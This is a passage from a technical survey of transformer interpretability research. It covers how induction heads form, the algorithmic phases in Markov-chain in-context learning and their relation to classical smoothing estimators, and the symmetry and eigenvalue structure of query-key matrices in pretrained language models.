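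Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, removed both restrictions for a related task. Each sequence contains $N$ pairs of items and labels, and the model has to supply one item's label. Random position vectors, redrawn for every sequence, link each label to its item, so the position block has to learn this relation rather than memorise a list of positions. The model is again a disentangled transformer with merged matrices, and all its weights start at zero. Muşat and colleagues proved that during training on the full data distribution, the weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace, however many weights the model has. In experiments, three of the 19 dimensions became large, and training those three alone gave almost the same loss curve.

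They then solved for the order in which these three grow, assuming that the inputs are orthonormal and the query always refers to the last pair:

| Order | Part | Time needed | Why it can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Output block | Order $N$ | Untrained attention averages the context, which includes the right label |
| 2 | Second-layer matching | Order $N^2$ | Even an untrained first layer stores a trace of each item at its label |
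| 3 | First-layer position block | Order $N^2$ | The other two parts can now use what it retrieves |

This order is the reverse of the one in the staged proof. Someone tracking only the position block during training would see little change until the other parts of the circuit had formed.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extend the result to additive residual streams, several heads and deeper models. Their tasks place groups of tokens at random distances from each other, so absolute positions carry no information. In the subspace they identify, the position part of each interaction matrix can only be a combination of the identity and shifts by a fixed number of steps. They prove that training never leaves this subspace if it starts there. Their experiments suggest that training from an arbitrary start enters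 it, but they do not prove this. The proof also assumes orthonormal embeddings, merged query-key matrices and fixed value-output paths that write to separate directions.

One experiment used three layers with one head each. An induction circuit needs two layers, so it could form in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, and the initial weights determined which. Small changes in those weights could switch the outcome sharply between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and either of the other two. The boundary between those other two, which both have the previous-token step in layer 1, was not sharp. A large initial weight in one circuit sometimes helped a different circuit form instead. When the circuit forms in layers 2 and 3, the previous-token step is in layer 2, so the first layer's position block would not show the graph even though the model uses it.

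### Ordinary residual streams

The clean quadrants that Nichani and colleagues found depend on tokens and positions having separate coordinates. They also trained a standard two-layer model with fixed random embeddings, 30 coordinates and a multilayer perceptron between the attention layers. Its first-layer attention, averaged over 1,024 sequences, was again close to the adjacency matrix. In the random graph, though, the roots seemed to attend to the first position instead of spreading their attention. These results don't establish that the position block alone produced the attention pattern.

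Muşat and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer model with additive layers, separate query and key matrices, 32 tokens and 32 positions, then multiplied the embeddings into the trained matrices. The first layer's $P^\top M P$ had its largest entries just below the diagonal, with some noise elsewhere, so the position block can be recovered from a shared residual stream, at least in a small model.

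Choosing the blocks independently becomes harder when there are many more tokens than coordinates. With 30 coordinates for ten tokens and 20 positions, all the embeddings can be linearly independent, in which case some $M$ exists for any desired set of blocks. In a language model with 50,000 tokens and 768 coordinates, the embeddings can't all be linearly independent, so changing one block generally changes others.

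The head dimension also limits the rank of the query-key matrix, though not for the merged matrices in these experiments. The rank of an adjacency matrix is the number of distinct parents, so a chain of 20 positions whose last token is a root has rank 18. A head with a smaller dimension can't represent that matrix exactly, but it can still attend to the parents. For example, if the 20 position vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, $M$ can rotate them by one step with a rank of only 2. With a scale of about 61, the previous position would outscore its neighbours by 3 and get most of the attention. The position block would then be a smooth wave, quite unlike an adjacency matrix. Applying the softmax to each row would reveal the graph, which someone looking for isolated large entries could miss.

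### When attention does not show the graph

A single position block also can't store a graph that changes from one sequence to the next. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) studies Markov chains in which the relevant links depend on the context. It constructs a three-layer transformer that selects the right links from the sequence itself, and proves that its choice approaches the maximum-likelihood solution as sequences get longer. The first layer's weights in such a model can at most encode the candidate links.

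Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, found a more direct failure. They trained transformers to forecast several time series at once, then tried to recover which past values influence each series. They could recover a fairly accurate graph from the attention scores of one-layer models, but little of it from those of models with many layers. The deeper models had still learned the structure, as Wang and colleagues showed with a gradient-based method that traces each forecast back through all the layers to the inputs. Such methods can miss the key of a saturated induction head, but here they worked much better than attention. Attention scores probably failed in the deeper models because later layers attend to vectors that already mix information from many positions, rather than to the original content of each position. The comparison used attention scores,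 not effective matrices, so it doesn't show that the graph is absent from the weights.

Their models also learned spurious links when unobserved variables influenced several series, and accuracy fell as the number of such variables rose. The mutual-information argument would have the same problem, because two positions with a hidden common cause can have high mutual information even if neither influences the other, and the gradient would favour a link between them. In the task of Nichani and colleagues, the position block matches the causal graph because the task has no hidden common causes and every link runs forwards. On other data, it would be safer to say that the block shows which earlier positions help to predict later ones.

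## Markov chains, memorisation and the strength of token matching

In Nichani and colleagues' task, every sequence had a new transition matrix, so storing particular matrices did not help a model. It does help when all the training sequences come from a fixed collection of Markov chains. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) studied transformers trained on such a collection and found several "algorithmic phases", each with its own way of predicting. Gibson and colleagues reproduced these phases and worked out what the network computes in each.

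### Four ways to predict the next state

Gibson and colleagues drew $K$ transition matrices over ten states before training and kept them fixed. Each training sequence has up to 256 states and comes from one of these chains. The model has two layers, each with one attention head and a multilayer perceptron, and a residual stream of 64 coordinates. Four methods of prediction are available to it:

| Method | What it takes from the context | Probability of next state $\tau$ |
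|---|---|---|
| Frequency counting | How often each state occurs | $(n_\tau + 1)/(n + 10)$ |
| Transition counting | What has followed the current state $\mu$ | $(m_{\mu\tau} + 1)/(n_\mu + 10)$ |
| Recognition from frequencies | Which stored chains fit the state frequencies | Average over stored chains, weighted by fit |
| Recognition from transitions | Which stored chains fit the transitions | Average over stored chains, weighted by fit |

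Here $n$ is the number of states so far, $n_\tau$ is the number equal to $\tau$, $n_\mu$ is the number of earlier occurrences of the current state, and $m_{\mu\tau}$ is the number of those followed by $\tau$. The added 1s are pseudo-counts, which give some probability even to states that haven't occurred.

The two counting methods work on any chain, while recognition needs less context but works only on the $K$ stored chains. With 128 chains, ideal recognition from transitions is near its best after about 100 states, while transition counting needs about 10,000 to perform comparably.

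Every model began by counting frequencies. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains then learned to recognise those chains, first from frequencies and gradually from transitions, but failed on new ones. Models trained on more than 94 switched abruptly to counting transitions. Between about 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, longer training led the model to memorise the chains instead. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) found a similar plateau followed by a sudden drop in loss, and showed that transformers learn much faster when the state frequencies carry no useful information.

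### Measuring previous-state and induction-like attention

Gibson and colleagues identified the phases from attention as well as from predictions. They used two order parameters, a term from physics for quantities that are near zero in one phase and large in another. Writing $A^{(1)}$ and $A^{(2)}$ for the attention patterns of the two layers and $s_i$ for the state at position $i$, these are

$$\phi_\delta = \Big\langle \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{i=2}^{N} A^{(1)}_{i,i-1} \Big\rangle, \qquad \phi_\beta = \Big\langle \frac1N \sum_{n=2}^{N} \sum_{i=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_{i-1} = s_n]\, A^{(2)}_{n,i} \Big\rangle .$$

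The first measure is the average attention from a position to its predecessor. The second is the average attention to positions that follow an earlier copy of the current state, which is the pattern of an induction head. A further measure is the exponential of the attention's entropy, which gives the effective number of positions a head attends to.

In both frequency-based phases, the first layer spreads its attention over the whole context. In both transition-based phases, it attends to the previous state, so $\phi_\delta$ is large whether the model memorises or generalises. Only the second layer distinguishes these two phases, attending selectively when the model counts transitions and almost evenly when it recognises chains. A clear previous-position line in the first layer's position block is therefore not enough to show that the model has an induction head.

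Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. During transition counting, the second head's queries, keys and values came mainly through the first layer's perceptron, which the textbook induction circuit doesn't require. The matching matrix $E^\top M C E$ would leave out this route through the perceptron.

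### How the memorising model represents a chain

In the memorising phase, the first perceptron turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the context:

$$v_n = \frac1n \sum_{i \le n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i) .$$

The second perceptron then combines this average, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector, with the current state to make the prediction. The function $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear. If it added one vector for the first state to another for the second, the repeating sequences ABAB… and AABB… would have the same average, because both contain A and B equally often.

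A patching experiment supports this account. Gibson and colleagues gave a model trained on 128 chains a sequence from one chain and inserted the task vector from another. The model then applied the second chain's transition probabilities to the current state of the first sequence. Linear decoders could identify the chain from the task vectors when there were few enough chains for the size of the residual stream. They recovered transition frequencies less well from the task vectors than from vectors optimised only to identify the chain. It therefore appears that the task vector encodes which stored chain is likely and the weights hold the transition probabilities. Patching still worked for 64 and 128 chains, but the traced circuit was less complete, and many more connections were needed to recover the model's performance.

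The second layer attends almost evenly, so its scores hardly vary between positions. Its $M$ would reveal very little about this algorithm, because the perceptrons perform most of the computation.

### Why the number of chains decides

The threshold at 94 chains appears to depend on which circuit forms first. Memorising the chains takes longer when there are more of them, but the induction head forms after about the same number of training steps regardless. Once one circuit predicts well, it reduces the loss that would otherwise drive the other to form. Of 64 models trained on 94 chains from different initial weights, some developed an induction head early and others did not develop one within 50,000 steps.

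Two interventions moved the threshold as this explanation predicts. Cutting the gradient on previous-state attention to a tenth roughly doubled the number of chains needed for generalisation. Giving the second perceptron the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, which makes memorising easier, raised that number about tenfold. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (Lepage, Mary and Picard, 2025) also reports a threshold between memorising and estimating transitions, which depended on the sizes of both the transformer and the training set.

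*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) instead explains the preference for a strategy by how well it fits the data and how complex it is. Complexity alone doesn't easily explain the first intervention, which changed neither the architecture nor the accuracy of the available solutions. Complexity may explain the upper threshold better, because capacity seems to set that limit. In a simplified memorising network, removing one hidden layer from the second perceptron reduced the number of chains at which memorising still helped by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the first perceptron made almost no difference. The estimate of 7,000 is an extrapolation from how long models took to start memorising, and a second extrapolation, from the fraction of chains memorised, gave about 5,000.

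### Reducing attention to a few numbers

Gibson and colleagues built a smaller model to explain the abrupt jump to transition counting. It applies to the limit of infinitely many chains, where memorising is impossible. Like the disentangled transformer, it uses one-hot states and appends each head's output. It has no perceptrons, and it replaces rotary encoding with a learned bias for each offset. Its prediction is a weighted average of four distributions, one for each path from the input states to the output. The second layer's $M$ is a 20 × 20 matrix made of four 10 × 10 blocks.

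In this limit the ten states are interchangeable, so renaming them doesn't change the loss. Within each block, the diagonal entries therefore share one average gradient, and the off-diagonal entries share another. Each block becomes a multiple of the identity plus a constant added to every entry, which doesn't affect the softmax output. D'Angelo and colleagues proved that gradient flow preserves this form in a closely related model if training starts from symmetric weights, such as zeros. Each block can therefore be described by one number, and the whole model has eight parameters plus its position biases.

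Gibson and colleagues didn't force the blocks into this form during training, but they took it anyway. Starting from zero, only two attention parameters grew appreciably. One is $\delta$, the first layer's bias towards the previous position. The other is $\beta$, the diagonal of the block that compares the current state with the state stored at another position. The first layer's attention from position $i$ to its predecessor is

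$$\frac{e^\delta}{i + e^\delta - 1} .$$

With $\delta = 5$, this is 94% at position 10 but only 37% at position 256, because attention is spread over more positions. A head with the same $\delta$ can therefore work well as a previous-state head on short sequences but poorly on long ones.

When the embeddings and value-output path are also learned, $\beta$ is the mean diagonal entry of the effective matrix:

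$$\beta = \frac{1}{10}\, \mathrm{tr}\big(E^\top M C E\big) .$$

Because of the softmax, this mean is informative only relative to the off-diagonal entries.

### How well the reduced model fits

Like the full transformer, the reduced model plateaus at frequency counting and then its loss drops suddenly. At the plateau, $\delta$ and $\beta$ are near zero and the loss is almost flat, but small statistical biases push both upwards. $\beta$ is pushed up because the untrained first layer stores an average of all the states so far. A state that often follows $\mu$ has slightly more of $\mu$ in its stored average, by about $1/i$ at position $i$. These amounts add up to about $\log N$ over the sequence, so $\beta$ grows at a rate proportional to $(\log N)/N$. When $\delta$ and $\beta$ reach about 1, the loss falls steeply.

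The plateau should therefore last for a time proportional to $N/\log N$ if the model predicts only the last state, and to $N/(\log N)^2$ if it predicts every state. Gibson and colleagues tested this in a two-layer model with learned embeddings, separate query and key matrices and a perceptron at the output. Both predictions held when the model used a learned bias for each offset and was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. With the AdamW optimiser, which rescales gradients by their recent size, the length of the plateau hardly depended on $N$ when the model predicted every state. The predictions failed with rotary encoding. The transformer in their main experiments used both AdamW and rotary encoding, so the reduced model explains the shape of that transformer's transition better than the timing.

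Reducing the model to $\delta$ and $\beta$ lets us plot the loss as a surface over two variables and calculate why training leaves the plateau in the direction it does. But the reduction depends on the states being interchangeable. A finite collection of chains already breaks this symmetry, because some states may be more common or more predictable than others, and the memorising solution depends on those differences. Words in a language are even less interchangeable. A single $\beta$ can't describe a head that matches names strongly and commas weakly, even if it gives the correct average over the vocabulary.

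### What $\beta$ does to a set of counts

If $\delta$ is large, each position stores exactly the previous state. The second layer then gives a position the weight $e^\beta$ if its stored state matches the current one, and 1 if it doesn't. With $r_\tau$ for the number of non-matching positions that hold $\tau$, and $r$ for their total, the prediction is

$$\hat\pi(\tau) = \frac{e^\beta m_{\mu\tau} + r_\tau}{e^\beta n_\mu + r} .$$

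Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and the current one is A. Of the 20 positions that have a predecessor, four come right after an earlier A. Three of these are B and one is C. Of the other 16, five are A, two are B and nine are C.

| $\beta$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Attention on matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 40% |
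| 3 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 83% |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 99% |
| No limit | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 100% |

At $\beta = 0$ the head counts how often each state appears, and C is the most likely next state. At large $\beta$ it counts only the states that followed A, and B is the most likely. The same circuit also produces every estimate in between, so finding an induction head isn't enough to determine which estimate the model computes.

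The formula also describes a mixture. With $\gamma = e^\beta - 1$ and $N$ for the total number of positions (20 here), the prediction puts a weight of

$$\frac{\gamma n_\mu}{\gamma n_\mu + N}$$

on the observed transitions from the current state and the rest on the overall frequencies. At $\beta = 3$, the weight on the transitions is 79% in the example. It would be 49% if A had occurred only once before. This resembles Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, a classical method that mixes estimates from longer and shorter contexts. As D'Angelo and colleagues point out, the classical method fixes the mixing weights in advance, whereas here they depend on the counts in each sequence.

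Mixing is a drawback in long contexts. At $\beta = 3$, the overall frequencies count as much as one extra observation when there are 20 positions, and 105 when there are 2,000. If $\beta$ stays fixed while the context grows, the estimate therefore never converges to the true transition probabilities.

### Pseudo-counts from the start token

A token at the beginning of the sequence provides a different kind of smoothing. In D'Angelo and colleagues' construction, it has the same score $\kappa$ from every query, and its vector is an equal mixture of all the tokens. Attending to it moves the prediction towards the uniform distribution. For a chain with $S$ states in which only the previous state matters, setting $\kappa = \beta + \ln(\alpha S)$ gives, as $\beta$ grows,

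$$\hat\pi(\tau) = \frac{m_{\mu\tau} + \alpha}{n_\mu + \alpha S} .$$

This is additive smoothing with a pseudo-count of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ and ten states, it is the transition-counting method in Gibson and colleagues' task. Their reduced model has no such pseudo-counts.

In the example above, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 6$ require a $\kappa$ of about 7.1. The start token then has the weight of three matches and receives 43% of the attention. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.144, 0.569 and 0.287, very close to the exact values of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. In this construction, a position bias supplies most of the start token's score, so $M$ alone doesn't determine the size of the pseudo-count.

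### Trained models and classical estimators

D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer models on Markov chains with five tokens in which the next token depends on the previous two. There are 25 possible two-token contexts, so each occurs only two or three times on average in a sequence of 64 tokens, which makes counting exact matches unreliable. They compared their construction with all or nearly all its weights set by hand, a trained disentangled transformer, and a trained standard transformer with additive layers, normalisation and a perceptron.

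In the first task, the next-token probabilities for each context were independent of those for every other context, so additive smoothing with $\alpha = 1$ is the best possible estimator. Without a start token, the construction with $\beta = 100$ made the same errors as pure counting, which were large on short sequences. Adjusting $\beta$ to the sequence length brought the construction close to the optimum. The approximate formula used for this adjustment gives a $\beta$ of about 2.0 for 64 tokens and 4.4 for 1,024. With a start token, even $\beta = 100$ was nearly optimal. The trained transformers were close to the optimum with or without a start token.

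The two models had nearly the same error, but their attention patterns show that they smoothed in different ways. Without the start token, the second layer spread its attention over exact and partial matches, while with it, the second layer attended to exact matches and the start token. In the construction, an unusual prompt would distinguish the two models. A token that appears nowhere in the context has zero probability without the start token, however small $\beta$ is, but a positive probability with it.

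In the second task, contexts that ended in the same token had similar next-token probabilities, so partial matches were informative. All three kinds of model had lower error than additive smoothing with any of the fixed pseudo-counts tested. The construction needed only two trainable numbers, $\beta_1$ for a match on the most recent token and $\beta_2$ for a match on the one before it. The trained models attended to partial matches even though they had a start token. They learned a larger $\beta_1$ than $\beta_2$, which makes sense because only the most recent token determines which contexts are similar. D'Angelo and colleagues did not prove that the learned values are optimal. The classical baselines used additive smoothing, so it is unknown whether the transformers would beat a well-tuned Jelinek-Mercer estimator.

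### The same predictions without an induction head

Gibson and colleagues found a more extreme case of different mechanisms reaching similar loss. They forced the second attention layer to attend evenly to the whole context, which rules out an induction head. When the residual stream had about 100 coordinates, all four phases reappeared, including transition counting. A vector that size can hold the frequencies of all 100 possible transitions between ten states, and the second perceptron can look up the ones that start from the current state. In this model the second layer's $M$ has no effect and $\beta$ is zero, yet the predictions approximate those of an induction head.

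*Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites a proof that a single layer of Mamba, an architecture without attention, can implement additive smoothing for Markov chains, so attention isn't necessary for such smoothing. The paper compares transformers with the exact Bayesian prediction for a finite sequence, which is a more demanding test than comparing them with raw counts. A close match would not identify the mechanism, because an induction head and a task vector can both approximate that prediction. Distinguishing them requires inspecting the second layer's attention or intervening on it, for example by making it uniform after training. Uniform attention should reduce a model that relies on an induction head to something like frequency counting, but should have little effect on one that already averages over the context.

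## Symmetry and eigenvalues of the matrices in pretrained language models

In the toy models in the earlier sections, the experimenter designed the task and so knew which block of $M$ to look at. A pretrained language model can have over a thousand heads, and each $M$ can have thousands of unlabeled rows. Researchers have therefore used the weights alone to compute statistics of the whole matrix, such as its symmetry and eigenvalues.

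### Mutual and one-way scores

Every square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

$$M = M_s + M_a, \qquad M_s = \tfrac12 (M + M^\top), \qquad M_a = \tfrac12 (M - M^\top).$$

For any two residual-stream vectors $x$ and $y$, $x^\top M_s y$ equals $y^\top M_s x$, while $x^\top M_a y$ is minus $y^\top M_a x$. The symmetric part therefore adds the same amount to the score whichever vector is attending, and the antisymmetric part raises one score by as much as it lowers the other. The 2 × 2 matrix from the first worked example splits into

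$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 6 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2.5 \\ 2.5 & -2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -3.5 \\ 3.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The score from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ is $2.5 - 3.5 = -1$, and the score in the other direction is $2.5 + 3.5 = 6$. A vector's score with itself depends only on $M_s$, because $x^\top M_a x$ is always zero.

Because of the causal mask, only the later of two positions can attend to the other, so symmetry means that swapping their contents wouldn't change the score. For example, the score is the same when "cat" attends to an earlier "dog" as when "dog" attends to an earlier "cat".

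The squared Frobenius norms of the two parts add up to that of $M$, so the symmetric part has a well-defined share of the total:

$$\frac{\lVert M_s \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_F^2} = \frac12 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M^2)}{2 \lVert M \rVert_F^2} .$$

In the example it is 25.5 out of 50, or 51%.

### How the training objective affects symmetry

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, argue that the training objective determines how symmetric $M$ becomes. If we treat $M$ as one merged matrix and drop the softmax, each use of position $j$ as context for a prediction at position $i$ changes $M$ by a multiple of $\beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j^\top$, where $\beta_{ij}$ measures how much the prediction would gain from more attention to $j$. A model that predicts missing tokens from both sides can also use $i$ as context for $j$, which adds $\beta_{ji}\, x_j x_i^\top$.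 If the two coefficients are similar, the sum is nearly symmetric. With next-token prediction, each pair of positions contributes only one of the two terms.

This argument applies only partly to models such as BERT, which learn by filling in masked tokens. They usually predict 15 to 30% of the tokens, and a term has a partner only if both of its positions are predicted, so most terms are unpaired. In the first layer, many of the paired positions also hold the same mask embedding, which carries no information about the hidden word.

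Saponati and colleagues also argue that next-token training gives $M$ a few unusually long columns, which they call directionality. A long column $k$ means that the score depends heavily on coordinate $k$ of the attended position. Their proof has a gap. A token that serves as context adds a matrix $u y^\top$, where $y$ is its own embedding and $u$ is a weighted sum of the embeddings of the tokens that attend to it. They assume that $y$ varies equally in every coordinate and that $u$ doesn't. Under these assumptions, only the rows differ in expected squared length, which would favour a few long rows. The long columns in the measurements below therefore need a different explanation.

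The symmetry score is based on $\lVert M_s \rVert_F^2 - \lVert M_a \rVert_F^2$, divided by $\lVert M \rVert_F^2$. The directionality score is $(r - c)/(r + c)$, where $r$ and $c$ are the summed lengths of the unusually long rows and columns, so −1 means that only columns stand out. The table gives medians over the layers of some of the models tested:

| Model | Training | Symmetry | Directionality |
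|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Masked tokens | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| BERT-base | Masked tokens | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | Masked tokens | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| ModernBERT-base | Masked tokens | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | Next token | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Next token | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| LLaMA2-70B | Next token | 0.02 | −0.24 |
| Mistral-7B | Next token | 0.00 | −0.58 |

The masked models generally have higher symmetry scores, but the two groups overlap, since DistilGPT2 (0.19) scores slightly higher than ModernBERT. BERT-tiny is the most directional model in the table even though it was trained on masked tokens. The two LLaMA2 models have the same training objective but different symmetry scores, so the objective isn't the only factor. Grouped-query attention may be another, since LLaMA2-70B and Mistral-7B use it and LLaMA2-7B doesn't.

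It is unclear how to convert these scores into shares, because the published formula contains a factor of 2 that would give fully symmetric matrices a score of 2, while the paper says they score 1. BERT-base's symmetric share is either 75% or 63%, depending on which scale the software used. The scores also describe the sum of $M$ over all the heads in a layer, a matrix that no individual head uses, so two strongly one-way heads whose matrices are transposes of each other would have a perfectly symmetric sum.

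Saponati and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by training their own models with the same 12-layer architecture on masked-token and next-token prediction. Symmetry started near zero and rose much further with masked-token training than with next-token training on all three datasets. Under next-token training, the middle layers became strongly antisymmetric.

They then initialized masked-token models with $W_K = W_Q$, which makes $M$ symmetric at the start of training. The last column shows how much less training the symmetrically initialized model needed to reach the ordinary model's final loss.

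| Model and data | Ordinary loss | Loss with symmetric start | Training saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, Jigsaw | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4 layers, Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 layers, Red Pajama | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 layers, Jigsaw | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12 layers, Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 layers, Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

The gains are smaller in the larger model. They may also have a cause other than symmetry, because $W_K = W_Q$ gives $x^\top M x = \lVert W_Q x \rVert^2$, which is never negative, so every head starts out attending to positions similar to its own. The matrix $-W_Q^\top W_Q$ is also symmetric but makes heads start out attending to dissimilar positions, so training from it would help separate the two explanations.

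### Why half the eigenvalues are negative

O'Desky measured each of the 9,512 heads in fourteen next-token models separately. In every head, the symmetric part of the query-key matrix had exactly $2d_h$ nonzero eigenvalues, and exactly half of them were negative. For each head in GPT-2 small, this gives 64 positive, 64 negative and 640 zero eigenvalues.

Such a regular pattern looks like a discovery about language, but it follows from the way a head computes its scores. The score of a vector with itself is the dot product of its query and its key, and any dot product is a difference of two squared lengths:

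$$x^\top M_s x = (W_Q x)^\top (W_K x) = \tfrac14 \lVert (W_Q + W_K)\, x \rVert^2 - \tfrac14 \lVert (W_Q - W_K)\, x \rVert^2 .$$

Each squared length is a sum of $d_h$ squares, so the expression has $d_h$ squares with a plus sign and $d_h$ with a minus sign. By Sylvester's law of inertia, if the functions being squared are linearly independent, the numbers of plus and minus signs equal the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues. The functions are independent whenever the $2d_h$ rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are, which is true for almost all weights if $2d_h$ is at most $d$. O'Desky also proves this result, but uses the rank of $M$ to show that neither sign can occur more than $d_h$ times.

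In the worked example, $W_Q = (1, 2)$ and $W_K = (3, -1)$. For a vector $(a, b)$ the formula gives

$$\tfrac14 (4a + b)^2 - \tfrac14 (2a - 3b)^2 = 3a^2 + 5ab - 2b^2 ,$$

which matches the symmetric part above. Its determinant is $3 \cdot (-2) - 2.5^2 = -12.25$. A negative determinant means one eigenvalue of each sign, and they are about 4.04 and −3.04. The full matrix $M$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0, neither of them negative. The theorem therefore doesn't undermine the use of positive eigenvalues as a test for token matching, which relies on the full effective matrix.

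The case $W_K = W_Q$ is an exception because the second squared length is zero, so no eigenvalue is negative. Almost any small change to the weights gives the head $d_h$ negative eigenvalues, all of them tiny. A head with $d_h = 64$ can therefore go from no negative eigenvalues to 64 while its scores hardly change.

Migliarini had proposed that negative eigenvalues caused the behaviour of one "self-suppressing" head in GPT-2, after finding that 33 of 64 eigenvalues were negative. O'Desky points out that these were only the 64 largest of the head's 128 nonzero eigenvalues, and that half of the 128 are negative, as in every other GPT-2 head, so the presence of negative eigenvalues can't explain what distinguishes this one.

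The sizes of the eigenvalues and the directions of their eigenvectors might help predict a token's score with itself. A negative eigenvalue lowers that score only to the extent that the token's vector points along the corresponding eigenvector. In the worked example, the same matrix gives $(1, 0)$ a score of 3 with itself and $(0, 1)$ a score of −2.

### What training changes

To see what training adds, O'Desky compared trained heads with products of random Gaussian matrices of the same dimensions. The expected symmetric share of a random product is $\frac12 + \frac{1}{2d}$, whatever the head dimension. It is slightly above one half because symmetric matrices have $d(d+1)/2$ free entries and antisymmetric ones have $d(d-1)/2$. For GPT-2 small, this baseline is 50.07%. Depending on the model, 76 to 99% of trained heads were above the baseline, and some were almost entirely symmetric. Next-token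 training therefore doesn't prevent symmetry, but the gradient argument for masked models doesn't explain why it appears in these models.

Training also changes the sizes of the eigenvalues. O'Desky sorts the positive and negative eigenvalues of $M_s$ by size, pairs them off and divides $\lVert M \rVert_F^2$ into four shares, which he calls the profile of the head:

| Share | Worked example | Typical random matrix |
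|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric part | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Positive and negative eigenvalues that balance | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Surplus where the positive one is larger | 0.02 | 0 |
| Surplus where the negative one is larger | 0 | 0 |

Among the trained heads, 57% had a mainly positive surplus and 14% a mainly negative one, while in the rest the surplus was at most 2% of the symmetric part. The mix varied between model families. In OPT-125M, 79% of heads were mainly positive and 4% mainly negative, compared with 23% and 22% in BLOOM-7B1. A positive surplus favours attention to similar vectors when the vectors are spread evenly over all directions, but residual-stream vectors are not, so it may not have the same effect on them.

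In thirteen of the fourteen models, the profiles lay close to those of rank-one matrices, whose first two shares are equal and whose surplus has only one sign. The matrices are nevertheless far from rank one: the median head scored 48.5 on a standard measure of how many directions carry most of the weight. O'Desky partly explains the profiles by observing that the sorted positive and negative eigenvalues in each head are nearly proportional, so the sign with the larger magnitude in the first pair tends to have the larger magnitude in every pair. This explains the one-sided surplus but not the equality of the first two shares. He also leaves open whether these patterns come from the data, the optimiser or the split into queries and keys. Comparison with a random baseline shows that training changed something, but separating these causes would need further controls, such as training the same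 model on scrambled text.

The shares also depend on the scale of the coordinates. In most models, normalisation includes multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain before an attention head uses it, but O'Desky leaves normalisation out of his analysis. In the worked example, a gain of 2 on the second coordinate would raise the symmetric share from 51% to 56%. The number of negative eigenvalues would stay at one, since it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

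### A formula for the matrix early in training

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximate formula for the whole matrix at the start of training on ordinary text. The model has only attention layers, with one-hot tokens and one merged query-key matrix per layer, so $M$ has a row and a column for each word. A learned bias for each offset represents position. All the matrices start at or near zero and train together.

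Let $t$ be the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. When $t$ is small and the steps are many, the leading terms are

$$\text{output} \approx t\, B, \qquad \text{value} \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\, \Phi^\top B^\top, \qquad M \approx \frac{t^4}{8}\, Q .$$

Both $B$ and $\Phi$ come from counts in the training text: $B$ records which words directly follow which, and $\Phi$ records which words tend to appear anywhere before a given word in its context. The fourth power arises because the gradient for $M$ contains the product of the output and value matrices, which grows as $t^3/2$. At $t = 0.1$ the three coefficients are 0.1, 0.005 and 0.0000125, so attention scores still barely differ between words long after the model has started to learn which words follow which.

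The matrix $Q$ combines these statistics. For every next word in the corpus, the formula scores each earlier word by how typically it precedes that next word or words that could replace it. It then subtracts the average over the context and assigns the result to the pair of current and earlier words. An entry of $M$ is therefore large if seeing the earlier word helps to predict what follows the current one. Nothing in this calculation makes $Q$ symmetric. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, $\Phi$ links "fish" to "pond" and "lake", and the measure of interchangeability links "happy" to "sad" and "excited".

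Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between the trained and predicted query-key matrices never fell below 0.999. At a rate ten times higher, every weight matrix still had a similarity above 0.7 after 100 passes through the data, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. This agreement is more convincing than the theorem behind the predictions because, as stated, the theorem's error bound for $M$ exceeds the leading term at every learning rate the theorem covers.

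The query-key matrix can be predicted accurately, but the predicted component has little effect on the model's loss. Removing it from the query-key matrix of one layer at a time raised the loss from 5.349 to at most 5.361. Removing the predicted component from a value matrix raised the loss to between 6.2 and 6.5, and removing it from the output matrix raised it to 8.3.

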